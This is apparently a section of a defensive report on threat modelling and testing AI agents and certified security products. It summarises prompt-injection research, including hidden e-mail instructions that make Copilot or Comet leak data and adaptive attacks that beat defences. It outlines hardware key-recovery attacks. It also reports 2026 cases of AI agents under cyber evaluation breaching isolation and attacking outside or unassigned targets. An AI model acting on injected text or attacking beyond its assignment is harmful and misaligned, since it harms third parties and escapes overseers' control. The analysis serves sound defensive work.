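The first three tests examine the confirmation gate, which is deterministic code outside the model, so one well-chosen test can represent many requests. If a code auditor can also show that every change to a bank account passes through the gate, testers don't have to guess how an attacker might word an e-mail, because the gate never reads the e-mail. The vendor can run these tests automatically before each release. The gate could still have a bug that appears only in an untested situation, such as two changes arriving at once, but a programmer who finds the bug can fix it and add a test for it.

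A tester can only estimate how well the model resists instructions hidden in e-mails, by trying some examples. The tester can't list all the e-mails an attacker might write, and reading the model's weights would not show how it will respond to each of them.

For this reason, some testers treat the model as a possible attacker. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published on the website of the security firm NCC Group, recommends denying a model access to anything an attacker shouldn't reach. It describes "soft" controls, such as a second model that watches the first, as useful extra layers but inadequate as the main defence. In the first test in the table, the tester follows this advice by taking the agent's place and sending the worst request the agent could make.

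### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose the agent resists all 300 hostile e-mails. The calculation is the one used earlier for the evaluator's 200 e-mails, and finds the rate *p* at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation. If the manufacturer later receives 10,000 hostile e-mails, a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 100 successes. There may be none, but the test can't rule out that many with the usual degree of confidence. Lowering the bound to one success in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts with no successes.

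When an attack succeeds in this test, the agent only requests a false change, which the gate holds until a clerk confirms it. If clerks wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of 100 such requests, five suppliers' payments would go to the attacker, compared with up to 100 without the gate. A company with a sound gate therefore needs only a rough estimate of how well the model resists attacks, while one that relies on the model alone needs an estimate so precise that few tests could provide it.

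The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the tester wrote ten e-mails and lightly reworded each one 30 times, the 300 results might contain little more information than ten. The upper bound after ten failed attempts is 26 per cent.

The more serious assumption is that future attacks will resemble the tester's. The bound does not apply to a kind of attack that was not in the sample, however many e-mails the tester sent.

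### Attackers who adapt

A *fixed* attack set contains attacks written before their author saw the defence. An *adaptive* attacker watches how the system responds and revises the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 12 published defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, in which users get a model to break its own rules. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

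A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against two defences that rely on extra wording in the prompt, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. For a model specially trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. One detector did better than the others but still let through 71 per cent of adaptive attacks.

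Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past each of the eight defences tested more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested three of the defences that Nasr's group had broken. The defences again did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time. This test used 40 cases selected for being vulnerable, so the figure is not an average for all cases. Nasr's group reached higher rates against the same three defences, which suggests that the result of an adaptive test depends a good deal on the model and the attacker's skill.

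These percentages are not forecasts of fraud. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some tests, the detector's own confidence scores, whereas someone e-mailing the payment agent would see an acknowledgement at most. But it is hard to know how much an attacker can learn, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

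A short test can also underestimate how often attacks succeed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that had been given three secrets to keep. An attacking program made ten attempts per round and developed the most successful ones further in the next round. One defence put security rules at both the beginning and the end of the chatbot's instructions. In the first 25 rounds, one attack in 250 (0.4 per cent) revealed something. An assessor who stopped there would have calculated an upper bound of about 1.9 per cent for the success rate. Over 277 rounds the rate was 3.8 per cent, and the chatbot eventually revealed its secrets. The assessor's bound would have been too low because the program learned from its earlier attacks.

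The scores also gave little warning, because they typically stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round. Combining the defences helped, even without any check on the chatbot's replies. In 5,000 attacks, the combination leaked some harmless fragments but no secrets.

The only kind of defence that had no leaks was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's secret instructions. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in this final test, but the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. A bigger problem is that the scoring software also looked for exact matches, so the filter blocked nearly everything the scorer could have counted. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a disguised secret could have got past both. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

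The experiment is still a useful warning for anyone testing a deterministic control. The filter correctly followed its rule, but the rule covered only exact copies. T1's gate would have the same weakness if its rule did not cover ways of evading approval, such as creating a second record for an existing supplier. The assessors should therefore test whether the rule is broad enough, as well as whether the code follows it.

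People can often find attacks that programs miss. In one part of the study by Nasr's group, human participants together succeeded in every scenario, while an automated attack succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the humans because more than 500 people entered the competition, but a widely used product will also have many attackers.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so a real attacker would normally have a harder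 task.

Even a success rate of 0.5 per cent gives an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier competition, measured the effect of repeated attempts. With one attempt each, attacks from the competition produced between 20 and 60 per cent of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100 per cent for most models.

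The range between models also matters when the vendor updates the agent. If the manufacturer received 10,000 e-mails as effective as the competition's attacks, the most resistant model would obey about 50 of them and the least resistant about 850. The vendor could switch from one model to another overnight, and the old test result would then be of very little use for judging the agent's security.

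Security testing has to continue. NIST argues that evaluations need to evolve constantly because adversaries look for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition that Dziemian's group described ran five more times between January and August 2026, and its organiser has since started a three-week contest against complete agent products. AIUC-1's quarterly retests have the same purpose.

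### Reading an agent's code

Testing an agent by attacking its model can miss faults in the *runtime*, the ordinary code that assembles the agent's prompts, runs its tools and checks its permissions. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits this code in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer and can use their files, browser and passwords.

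They began with a data-flow diagram, much as the manufacturer's team did. It had three main trust boundaries: where the user's input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to its tools, and where it contacts the network. At each boundary they asked what data an attacker could control, what powerful operation came next, and which code lay between the data and the operation. They used the last answer to decide which code to read.

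They then used STRIDE to sort the possible weaknesses into five categories:

| STRIDE category | Category in the audit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Prompt handling | Untrusted text ends up in the agent's memory |
| Tampering | Running tools | A file name contains a command, and the agent runs it |
| Elevation of privilege | Permissions and isolation | A tool can reach files outside its own folder |
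| Information disclosure | Network and communication | The agent writes a password to a log |
| Spoofing | Authentication and authorisation | The agent accepts a request without checking who sent it |

Tampering appears twice because different code handles prompts and tools, and a search for one kind of mistake would not find the other. Zhang and colleagues left out repudiation. They included denial of service only when the cause is visible in the code, such as a missing limit on file size. Their categories would therefore not cover T5, the clerk who denies approving a payment, and would cover little of T6, the flood of invoices.

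The audit drew on 446 security advisories for OpenClaw, published between January and May 2026. Zhang and colleagues studied 229 of them and wrote search rules for two code-scanning programs, Semgrep and CodeQL. They tested the rules on 217 later advisories that they had not looked at while writing them. With the programs' standard rules, Semgrep detected 21.7 per cent of the later vulnerabilities and CodeQL 13.8 per cent. The new rules raised detection to 66.8 per cent for Semgrep and 75.1 per cent for CodeQL.

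The improvement was probably smaller than it appears. A vulnerability counted as detected if the scanner flagged anything in a file that programmers later changed to fix it, even if the flagged line was unrelated to the problem. The comparison also covers only vulnerabilities already found and published.

Several of these faults would be almost impossible to see in a design-level threat table. For example, OpenClaw inserted the name of the user's working folder into the model's instructions without cleaning it, so anyone who could choose that name could add their own instructions. A diagram would show data flowing from the user's files to the agent, but probably not that the data included a folder's name. Similarly, a table might require the agent to check permission before using a tool, but a reviewer would have to read the code to see that the check happens after the tool has run.

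The rules performed worst on incomplete *denylists*, where nothing in the code looks wrong. A denylist names things that a program must block, and it fails if an entry is missing. Even with the new rules, Semgrep detected 37.5 per cent of these faults and CodeQL 50 per cent. A scanner can't detect a missing entry without information about what the list is supposed to block. A threat table can supply that information, so an auditor with both the code and the table has an advantage over one with only the code.

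Scanning also creates a lot of review work. On the complete current version of OpenClaw, the two scanners reported 3,473 and 3,756 possible problems. One reviewer checked 25 from each, and only three in each sample (12 per cent) matched the kind of weakness the rule described. The share among all the reports may be lower, because the rules that raised the most alarms produced none of the matches. At ten minutes each, checking all of Semgrep's reports would take one person more than 14 weeks. A company might reasonably start with the narrower rules.

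### A browser tested before launch

Outside assessments usually stay private, but *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes one in some detail. Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its assistant can read web pages and use the browser on the user's behalf, including on sites where the user is logged in. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test these features before launch.

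Trail of Bits started with a threat model that had two trust zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. The assistant's tools could move data between them, which suggested that a hostile web page might use the assistant to steal private information. In April 2025, the testers tried this with pages they had built. When a user asked the assistant to summarize one of them, it collected the user's Gmail messages and sent them to the testers' server.

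Trail of Bits developed several working attacks but doesn't report how often each one succeeded. One attack stopped working after the testers corrected accidental spelling mistakes in it. If they had spelled everything correctly the first time, they might have recorded that the assistant resisted the attack.

Perplexity's head of security says the work helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. Comet came out in July 2025. On 20 August, according to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*, the rival browser company Brave published a report on security problems in Comet. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes the vulnerability Brave had found, another indirect prompt injection. Brave disclosed a further one in October. The faults were real, although Brave had a commercial reason to look for them because it was developing a similar assistant.

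The testers may have missed the August vulnerability in April, or Perplexity may have introduced it afterwards. Either can happen with a competent assessment, because testers don't have time to try every path through a product and can't test code that hasn't been written. Perplexity's customers couldn't have used the published account to judge Comet at launch, because Trail of Bits did not post it until February 2026.

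When an assessment covers another customer's installation, the agent that the assessors tested may have had different tools or permissions from the buyer's. An AIUC-1 certificate has the same limitation. The buyer could compare the configuration in the report with its own and test the differences first.

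## Vulnerabilities and incidents after certification or testing

Trail of Bits tested Comet before launch, but a rival company reported a serious vulnerability in it a month after release. The much longer public record for certified products shows that people keep finding flaws in them after certification, but it is harder to tell which flaws certification should have caught.

### Counting vulnerabilities in certified products

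Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, collected the public records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived, to find which of the certified products had entries in the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The two sets of records share no product number, so the researchers wrote matching software that required the same vendor and main version number, then compared the wording of the product names.

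Two of the researchers checked the matches for a random sample of 100 certificates and judged 89 per cent of them correct. They had set the software to avoid false matches, which meant it would miss some real ones.

The software linked 362 certificates, about 7 per cent, to at least one vulnerability. The true share for certified products as a whole is probably higher, because the software found a matching product record for only 684 certificates. About half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that share is probably too high, since a product may enter the database only after somebody reports a flaw in it.

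The researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities in certified smart cards, affecting 23 certificates. They attribute the low count to the fact that the smart card industry doesn't use the database as its main way of reporting flaws, and they left smart cards out of the rest of the analysis.

About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date, so an evaluator could not have found them by searching public sources. The other 41 per cent were already public, but the vendor may have patched the certified version, and the public documents usually don't show whether it did.

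The most common weakness was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. Poor input checking and leaks of sensitive information came next. An earlier study of open-source software found much the same weaknesses. Certification has evidently not eliminated ordinary programming mistakes, but this similarity doesn't mean that certified products have as many of them as open-source software.

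Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products that had undergone a more demanding evaluation had fewer or milder vulnerabilities. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if products with higher assurance tend to have lower vulnerability figures:

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
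| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Flaw remediation | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A product's assurance level is therefore almost no help in predicting how many vulnerabilities people will find in it, but vulnerabilities in products with higher levels tend to be somewhat less severe. The correlation with severity is −0.34, which accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the rankings (0.34² ≈ 0.12), so "modest" seems a fairer description than the researchers' "strong". The correlation also doesn't prove that the extra scrutiny made the vulnerabilities less severe. Vendors that choose a high level may be more careful anyway, or may sell simpler products.

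The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. Products with higher requirements for flaw remediation, meaning the vendor's procedures for dealing with reported flaws, had slightly more vulnerabilities on record. The statistical test covered only negative correlations, so the paper doesn't examine this result further. One possible explanation is that vendors with good procedures publish more of the flaws they learn about. If so, a buyer who judged products by counting database entries would penalise vendors for disclosing flaws.

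The researchers also read 25 maintenance updates for products found to have vulnerabilities after certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions to make sure it stayed off. Another came three years after certification and fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified. Several updates include the claim that a vulnerability lay outside the evaluated target, but the reasons are given only in a report that isn't public.

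Such arguments about scope can't be settled from the count alone, because the software treats every part of a product as if a laboratory had evaluated it. The evaluation of one certified network camera, for example, assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network, but a flaw exploitable from that network would still add to the total. Separating flaws inside the scope from those outside it requires looking at individual cases.

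### ROCA

RSA is a method of encrypting and signing data. Its public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the primes can calculate the private key. Working out the primes is normally impractical, but a software library on chips made by Infineon generated primes with a structure that made them much easier to find.

The ROCA flaw, made public in October 2017, had been in devices certified at Evaluation Assurance Level 5 or above since at least 2012. Researchers found it by studying the statistics of large numbers of keys, without taking a chip apart or reading its code. An attacker needed only the public key to work out the private one. *Public disclosure*, by CRoCS, the Masaryk University research group that helped discover the flaw, put the cost of doing so at $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key.

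The library's flaw was probably within the evaluated scope. According to Janovsky and colleagues, two certificates for affected chips list the faulty version of the library as an optional part of the product. This doesn't prove that an evaluator studied how the library chose primes, and CRoCS doesn't discuss whether one did. But Patel notes that the vulnerability analysis for these chips was described as covering attackers with high attack potential, so a buyer could reasonably have expected protection against an attack this cheap.

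The certificates also gave limited help in identifying who was affected. In June 2017, four months before the public announcement, a confidential memo about the flaw went to every EU member state and named two certified products. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with those cards.

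Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the connection through the references between certificates. Starting from the two products in the memo, they reached more than a hundred certificates, but not the Estonian one. They found it only by starting from every chip that contained the faulty version of the library. The manufacturer with the payment agent could face the same difficulty if someone found a flaw in a component that its vendor had bought from another company. If the manufacturer kept a list of components and versions with the threat table, it could check within minutes whether the agent contained the flawed component.

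### TPM-Fail and Minerva

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that keeps a computer's secret keys and signs data with them, so that other software never sees the keys. Many TPMs use a signature method called ECDSA. To sign a message, the chip picks a new random number *k* and calculates:

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *dr*) mod *n*

Here *d* is the private key, *h* is a digest of the message, *r* is a number derived from *k*, and *n* is a public constant. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. If someone discovered *k* for a single signature, they could rearrange the formula and calculate the private key:

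*d* = (*sk* − *h*) / *r* mod *n*

Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019), in *TPM-FAIL*, found that some Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) signed slightly faster when *k*, the secret random number generated for each signature, began with several zeros. An attacker who times enough signatures can pick out the fast ones and combine what they reveal about *k* to recover the private key, *d*. The attack took fewer than 40,000 observations on an STMicroelectronics chip certified at Common Criteria EAL 4+.

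This flaw was within the scope of the certification. The Protection Profile for TPMs requires them to resist timing attacks, and the evaluation of such chips normally includes testing for timing leaks. The laboratory had therefore examined the chip for weakness to the kind of attack that later broke it. STMicroelectronics produced a corrected version, which resisted the attack when the researchers tested it about four months after reporting the problem.

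CRoCS's *Minerva* describes an attack that used a leak in the Athena IDProtect smart card to recover the private key from 2,100 signatures in about half an hour. The card had a Common Criteria certificate, but its ECDSA function was explicitly outside the certified security requirements.

The card used a separately certified software toolbox from Atmel. The toolbox offered secure and fast versions of its signing functions, and its Security Target stated that the fast versions lacked protection and "must not be used for secure data". CRoCS suspected that the card used the fast versions, and the vendor confirmed it.

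Neither certificate contained a false claim about the function. The toolbox's warning was in effect an objective for the environment, and the company that built the card didn't meet it. Two certificates might well have doubly reassured a customer, who would have had to read both sets of documents to learn that neither certificate covered the card's signatures.

### The paperclip attack

PIN-entry devices are the terminals where shoppers insert a bank card and type its PIN. For *Thinking inside the box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bought two widely used models online for less than $20 each. Both protected the bank's cryptographic keys fairly well, but the cards and terminals exchanged card details and PINs without encryption.

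The Ingenico i3300 terminal had a compartment at the back for optional cards. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a hole in the compartment's wall and touched the line that carried the data. The compartment could also have hidden a small recorder from the shopper. They repeated the attack in a London shop for a BBC programme, and the terminal's tamper alarms didn't go off.

The requirements clearly covered the attack. The Protection Profile required the terminal either to detect a PIN-tapping device with high probability or to respond in a way that kept the PIN safe. The terminal had also passed a separate evaluation by Visa. One way to meet Visa's standard was to show that inserting a bug would cost more than $25,000.

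The terminal had never received a Common Criteria certificate, although Drimer and colleagues called it certified in 2008 and Patel still does. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) explain in *How Certification Systems Fail* that a licensed laboratory had evaluated it under an arrangement run by the UK banks' trade body, but no government certification body had taken part. The trade body described such terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated", and vendors were free to advertise them as certified. The researchers asked for the certification report and the laboratory's name but received neither.

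The case is weak evidence about certification, because no national body reviewed the laboratory's work. It is more useful as a warning that a product can be called "evaluated" without that review. A buyer can check whether a product is on the official list of certificates and, if it isn't, should ask who reviewed the laboratory's findings.

### Certified parts in an uncertified system

Murdoch and colleagues describe another device, the IBM 4758, which protected banks' cryptographic keys. It held a genuine certificate at the highest level of FIPS 140, a US government standard for such equipment, and had layers of mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors to stop anyone from breaking in. But the evaluation didn't cover the most important part, the IBM software that controlled what users could do with the keys.

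The software was supposed to prevent users from exporting a strong 112-bit key protected by a weak 56-bit one. An attacker could, however, have the device generate two 56-bit keys, find each by trying every possibility, and join them into a 112-bit key that the device accepted as strong. This meant searching at most 2 × 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ possibilities instead of 2¹¹², and took about two days in 2001. The attacker could then use the joined key to export the bank's other keys and read them, without touching the mesh or the sensors.

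A vendor that leaves the AI agent out of a payment service's certification takes a similar risk when the agent is the only thing preventing a loss, because money could be lost even if the certified part works perfectly.

Murdoch and colleagues trace this problem to the Ware Report, a 1970 study for the US Department of Defense. It recommended certifying a system's design, certifying each installation and its operators' procedures, and recertifying periodically. In their view, the Common Criteria certifies only the design. A production security assessment does some of what certifying an installation would do, but no official body backs it.

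### Who pays the laboratory

The Ware Report expected the evaluators to act for the authority responsible for running the system. Under the US scheme that followed, the National Security Agency did the evaluations. Vendors now choose and pay a commercial laboratory, and Murdoch and colleagues argue that vendors will prefer one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Laboratories with high standards have complained of losing business.

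A government body supervises the laboratories, decides whether to issue each certificate, and can withdraw a laboratory's licence. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. This could mean that supervision is weak, or that withdrawal is a last resort and regular audits correct a laboratory long before it becomes necessary.

Janovsky and colleagues agree that the payments create a conflict of interest, and add that secrecy makes it harder to detect. Laboratories generally keep their test steps and results confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. If some of the tests were public, another laboratory could run them on the same product, which would make a lenient verdict easier to expose.

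The four famous flaws can't show how common lenient verdicts are or that certification fails in general. Showing that it fails would require a comparison with similar uncertified products. Suppose researchers find serious flaws in 7 of 100 certified payment products over five years. Certification may be doing some good if they find such flaws in 20 of 100 comparable uncertified products, but if they find them in only 7, customers may be getting very little for their money.

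Comparing vulnerabilities in certified and uncertified products fairly would be hard. Researchers may concentrate on certified products because breaking one attracts more attention, which would make certification look less effective than it is. Vendors that can afford an evaluation may also employ better programmers, which would bias the comparison in certification's favour. Correlations between vulnerabilities and assurance levels are a partial substitute because they compare more thorough evaluations with less thorough ones, but they include no uncertified products.

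Some individual failures are evidence against an evaluation even without a comparison group. TPM-Fail shows that one evaluation missed a weakness it was supposed to look for. Minerva doesn't show this, because the certificates had excluded the function that failed.

### EchoLeak

The public record for AI products is much shorter. One of the best-known cases is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's e-mails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an e-mail containing hidden instructions for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved that e-mail along with confidential material when the employee later asked a question, its answer could make the employee's browser send some of that material to the attacker, even if the employee didn't click on anything.

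Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. The vulnerability was demonstrated, but no one has reported a theft that used it.

Microsoft lists ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that Copilot complies with. Both cover how a company manages its work, so an auditor could properly have found that Microsoft met them while the vulnerability was present. EchoLeak doesn't contradict either certificate, because neither covered whether Copilot would keep confidential data from an outsider who sent it an e-mail. The Athena card's signatures were outside the scope of its certificate in much the same way.

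A management certificate could still have affected how Microsoft responded to the flaw. A company with a well-run management system should receive an outsider's report, find someone to fix the flaw and check whether related products have it too. Customers can't tell from the disclosure alone how much of Microsoft's response was due to certification.

### AI agents that went beyond their tests

In several cases in 2026, the danger came from the AI system being tested. AI companies test what a model can do before releasing it by having agents attempt cyberattacks. The targets are meant to be practice systems. These tests are safe only if the agents can't reach other systems, or don't attack the ones they can reach.

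Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents, which had been taking part in a cyber evaluation, were probably responsible. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they had reached another company's systems.

Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. The mistake was in the test environment, so a more accurate description of the models' abilities would not have prevented it.

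The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In some runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked. All the targets were simulated, so the attacks harmed no one. Because the safeguards were off, the test doesn't show how the released product would behave.

The British result is the most useful of the three for anyone planning a test. The model sometimes strayed from its assignment, but the simulation contained the consequences. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the barrier around the test failed. An instruction to stay within scope is a soft control, like the extra prompt wording that adaptive attackers usually defeat.

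Singh and colleagues' framework for AI sandboxes helps describe these failures. It treats the boundary, the monitoring and the means of intervention as separate parts of a test, each of which needs its own evidence. The boundary failed at OpenAI, but strengthening it would not have fixed the monitoring. The monitoring seems to have failed too, because the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents.

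The framework also includes attacks on the test itself, which corrupt the equipment or the evidence it produces. For example, if agents gain access to the scoring, a high score may no longer measure the ability the evaluators wanted to assess. A test could then mislead people inside the company as well as do harm outside it.

### Writing the missing rows afterwards

For each of these cases, somebody could have written a row in a threat table that called for a safe response:

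| Case | Threat | Failure mode | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An outsider's e-mail contains instructions for the assistant | Displaying an answer sends confidential data to the attacker | Displaying an answer sends no company data to any outside party |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents under test try to reach each other or outside systems | The test attacks a company that never agreed to take part | The network refuses every connection not in the test plan, stops the agents and alerts a person |
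| Anthropic's evaluations | An evaluation starts with the wrong settings | A real organisation becomes a target | The evaluation doesn't start unless a check confirms that the agent can reach only practice systems |
| The British simulation | An agent selects a target outside its assignment | The agent attacks something nobody asked it to attack | The system refuses any action against an unlisted target and ends the run |

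It is easy to name the right threat after reading an incident report, so these rows don't show that a team working in 2024 would have thought of it. A fairer experiment would give several teams the original designs without the outcomes and count how many identified an equivalent threat. The student experiments suggest that many teams would miss it.

A row in the table might not have prevented the incident either. OpenAI had clearly considered isolation, since its agents were supposed to be isolated. It seems to have lacked a control that worked, or a test that revealed the control didn't. Writing "the agents are isolated" in a table doesn't show that they are. To test the response in the second row, an engineer would take the agents' place before the evaluation and try to connect to another agent and to a harmless outside server that the company owns. Both attempts should fail and set off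 the alarm.

The wording of the response also matters in the EchoLeak row. A team might have written "block images from unknown websites", which names a control. A system could have passed a test of that control and still leaked data, because the researchers' attack sent the data through a Microsoft service that the browser already trusted. The same system would have failed a test of the broader response in the table.

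Three of the four rows have no outside attacker. A team that asked only what criminals might do would probably have left them out, so a table for an AI agent has to treat the agent as a possible adversary. A team can do this without believing the model has bad intentions, because the network blocks a forbidden connection whatever the reason for the attempt.

In the payment agent's table, T8 covers an honest mistake about a duplicate invoice, but no row covers an agent that starts doing things nobody asked for. The manufacturer could add a row, T9, for an agent that tries to contact any system other than the mail server and the payment service. T9 would require the network to refuse the connection, suspend the agent and alert the person on duty. An assessor could test this without the model, by sending forbidden requests from the agent's account.

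T9 would not cover harm through the connections that the agent needs for its work. For example, the agent has to send e-mails, which can carry confidential data or malicious files to anyone. The fixed template in T4 limits what an acknowledgement can contain, and the manufacturer could also have the mail server refuse any recipient who isn't in the supplier register. The manufacturer would need the same restrictions on the copy of the system that it gives its assessors, and would have to check that the restrictions work before anyone sends the copy a hostile e-mail.
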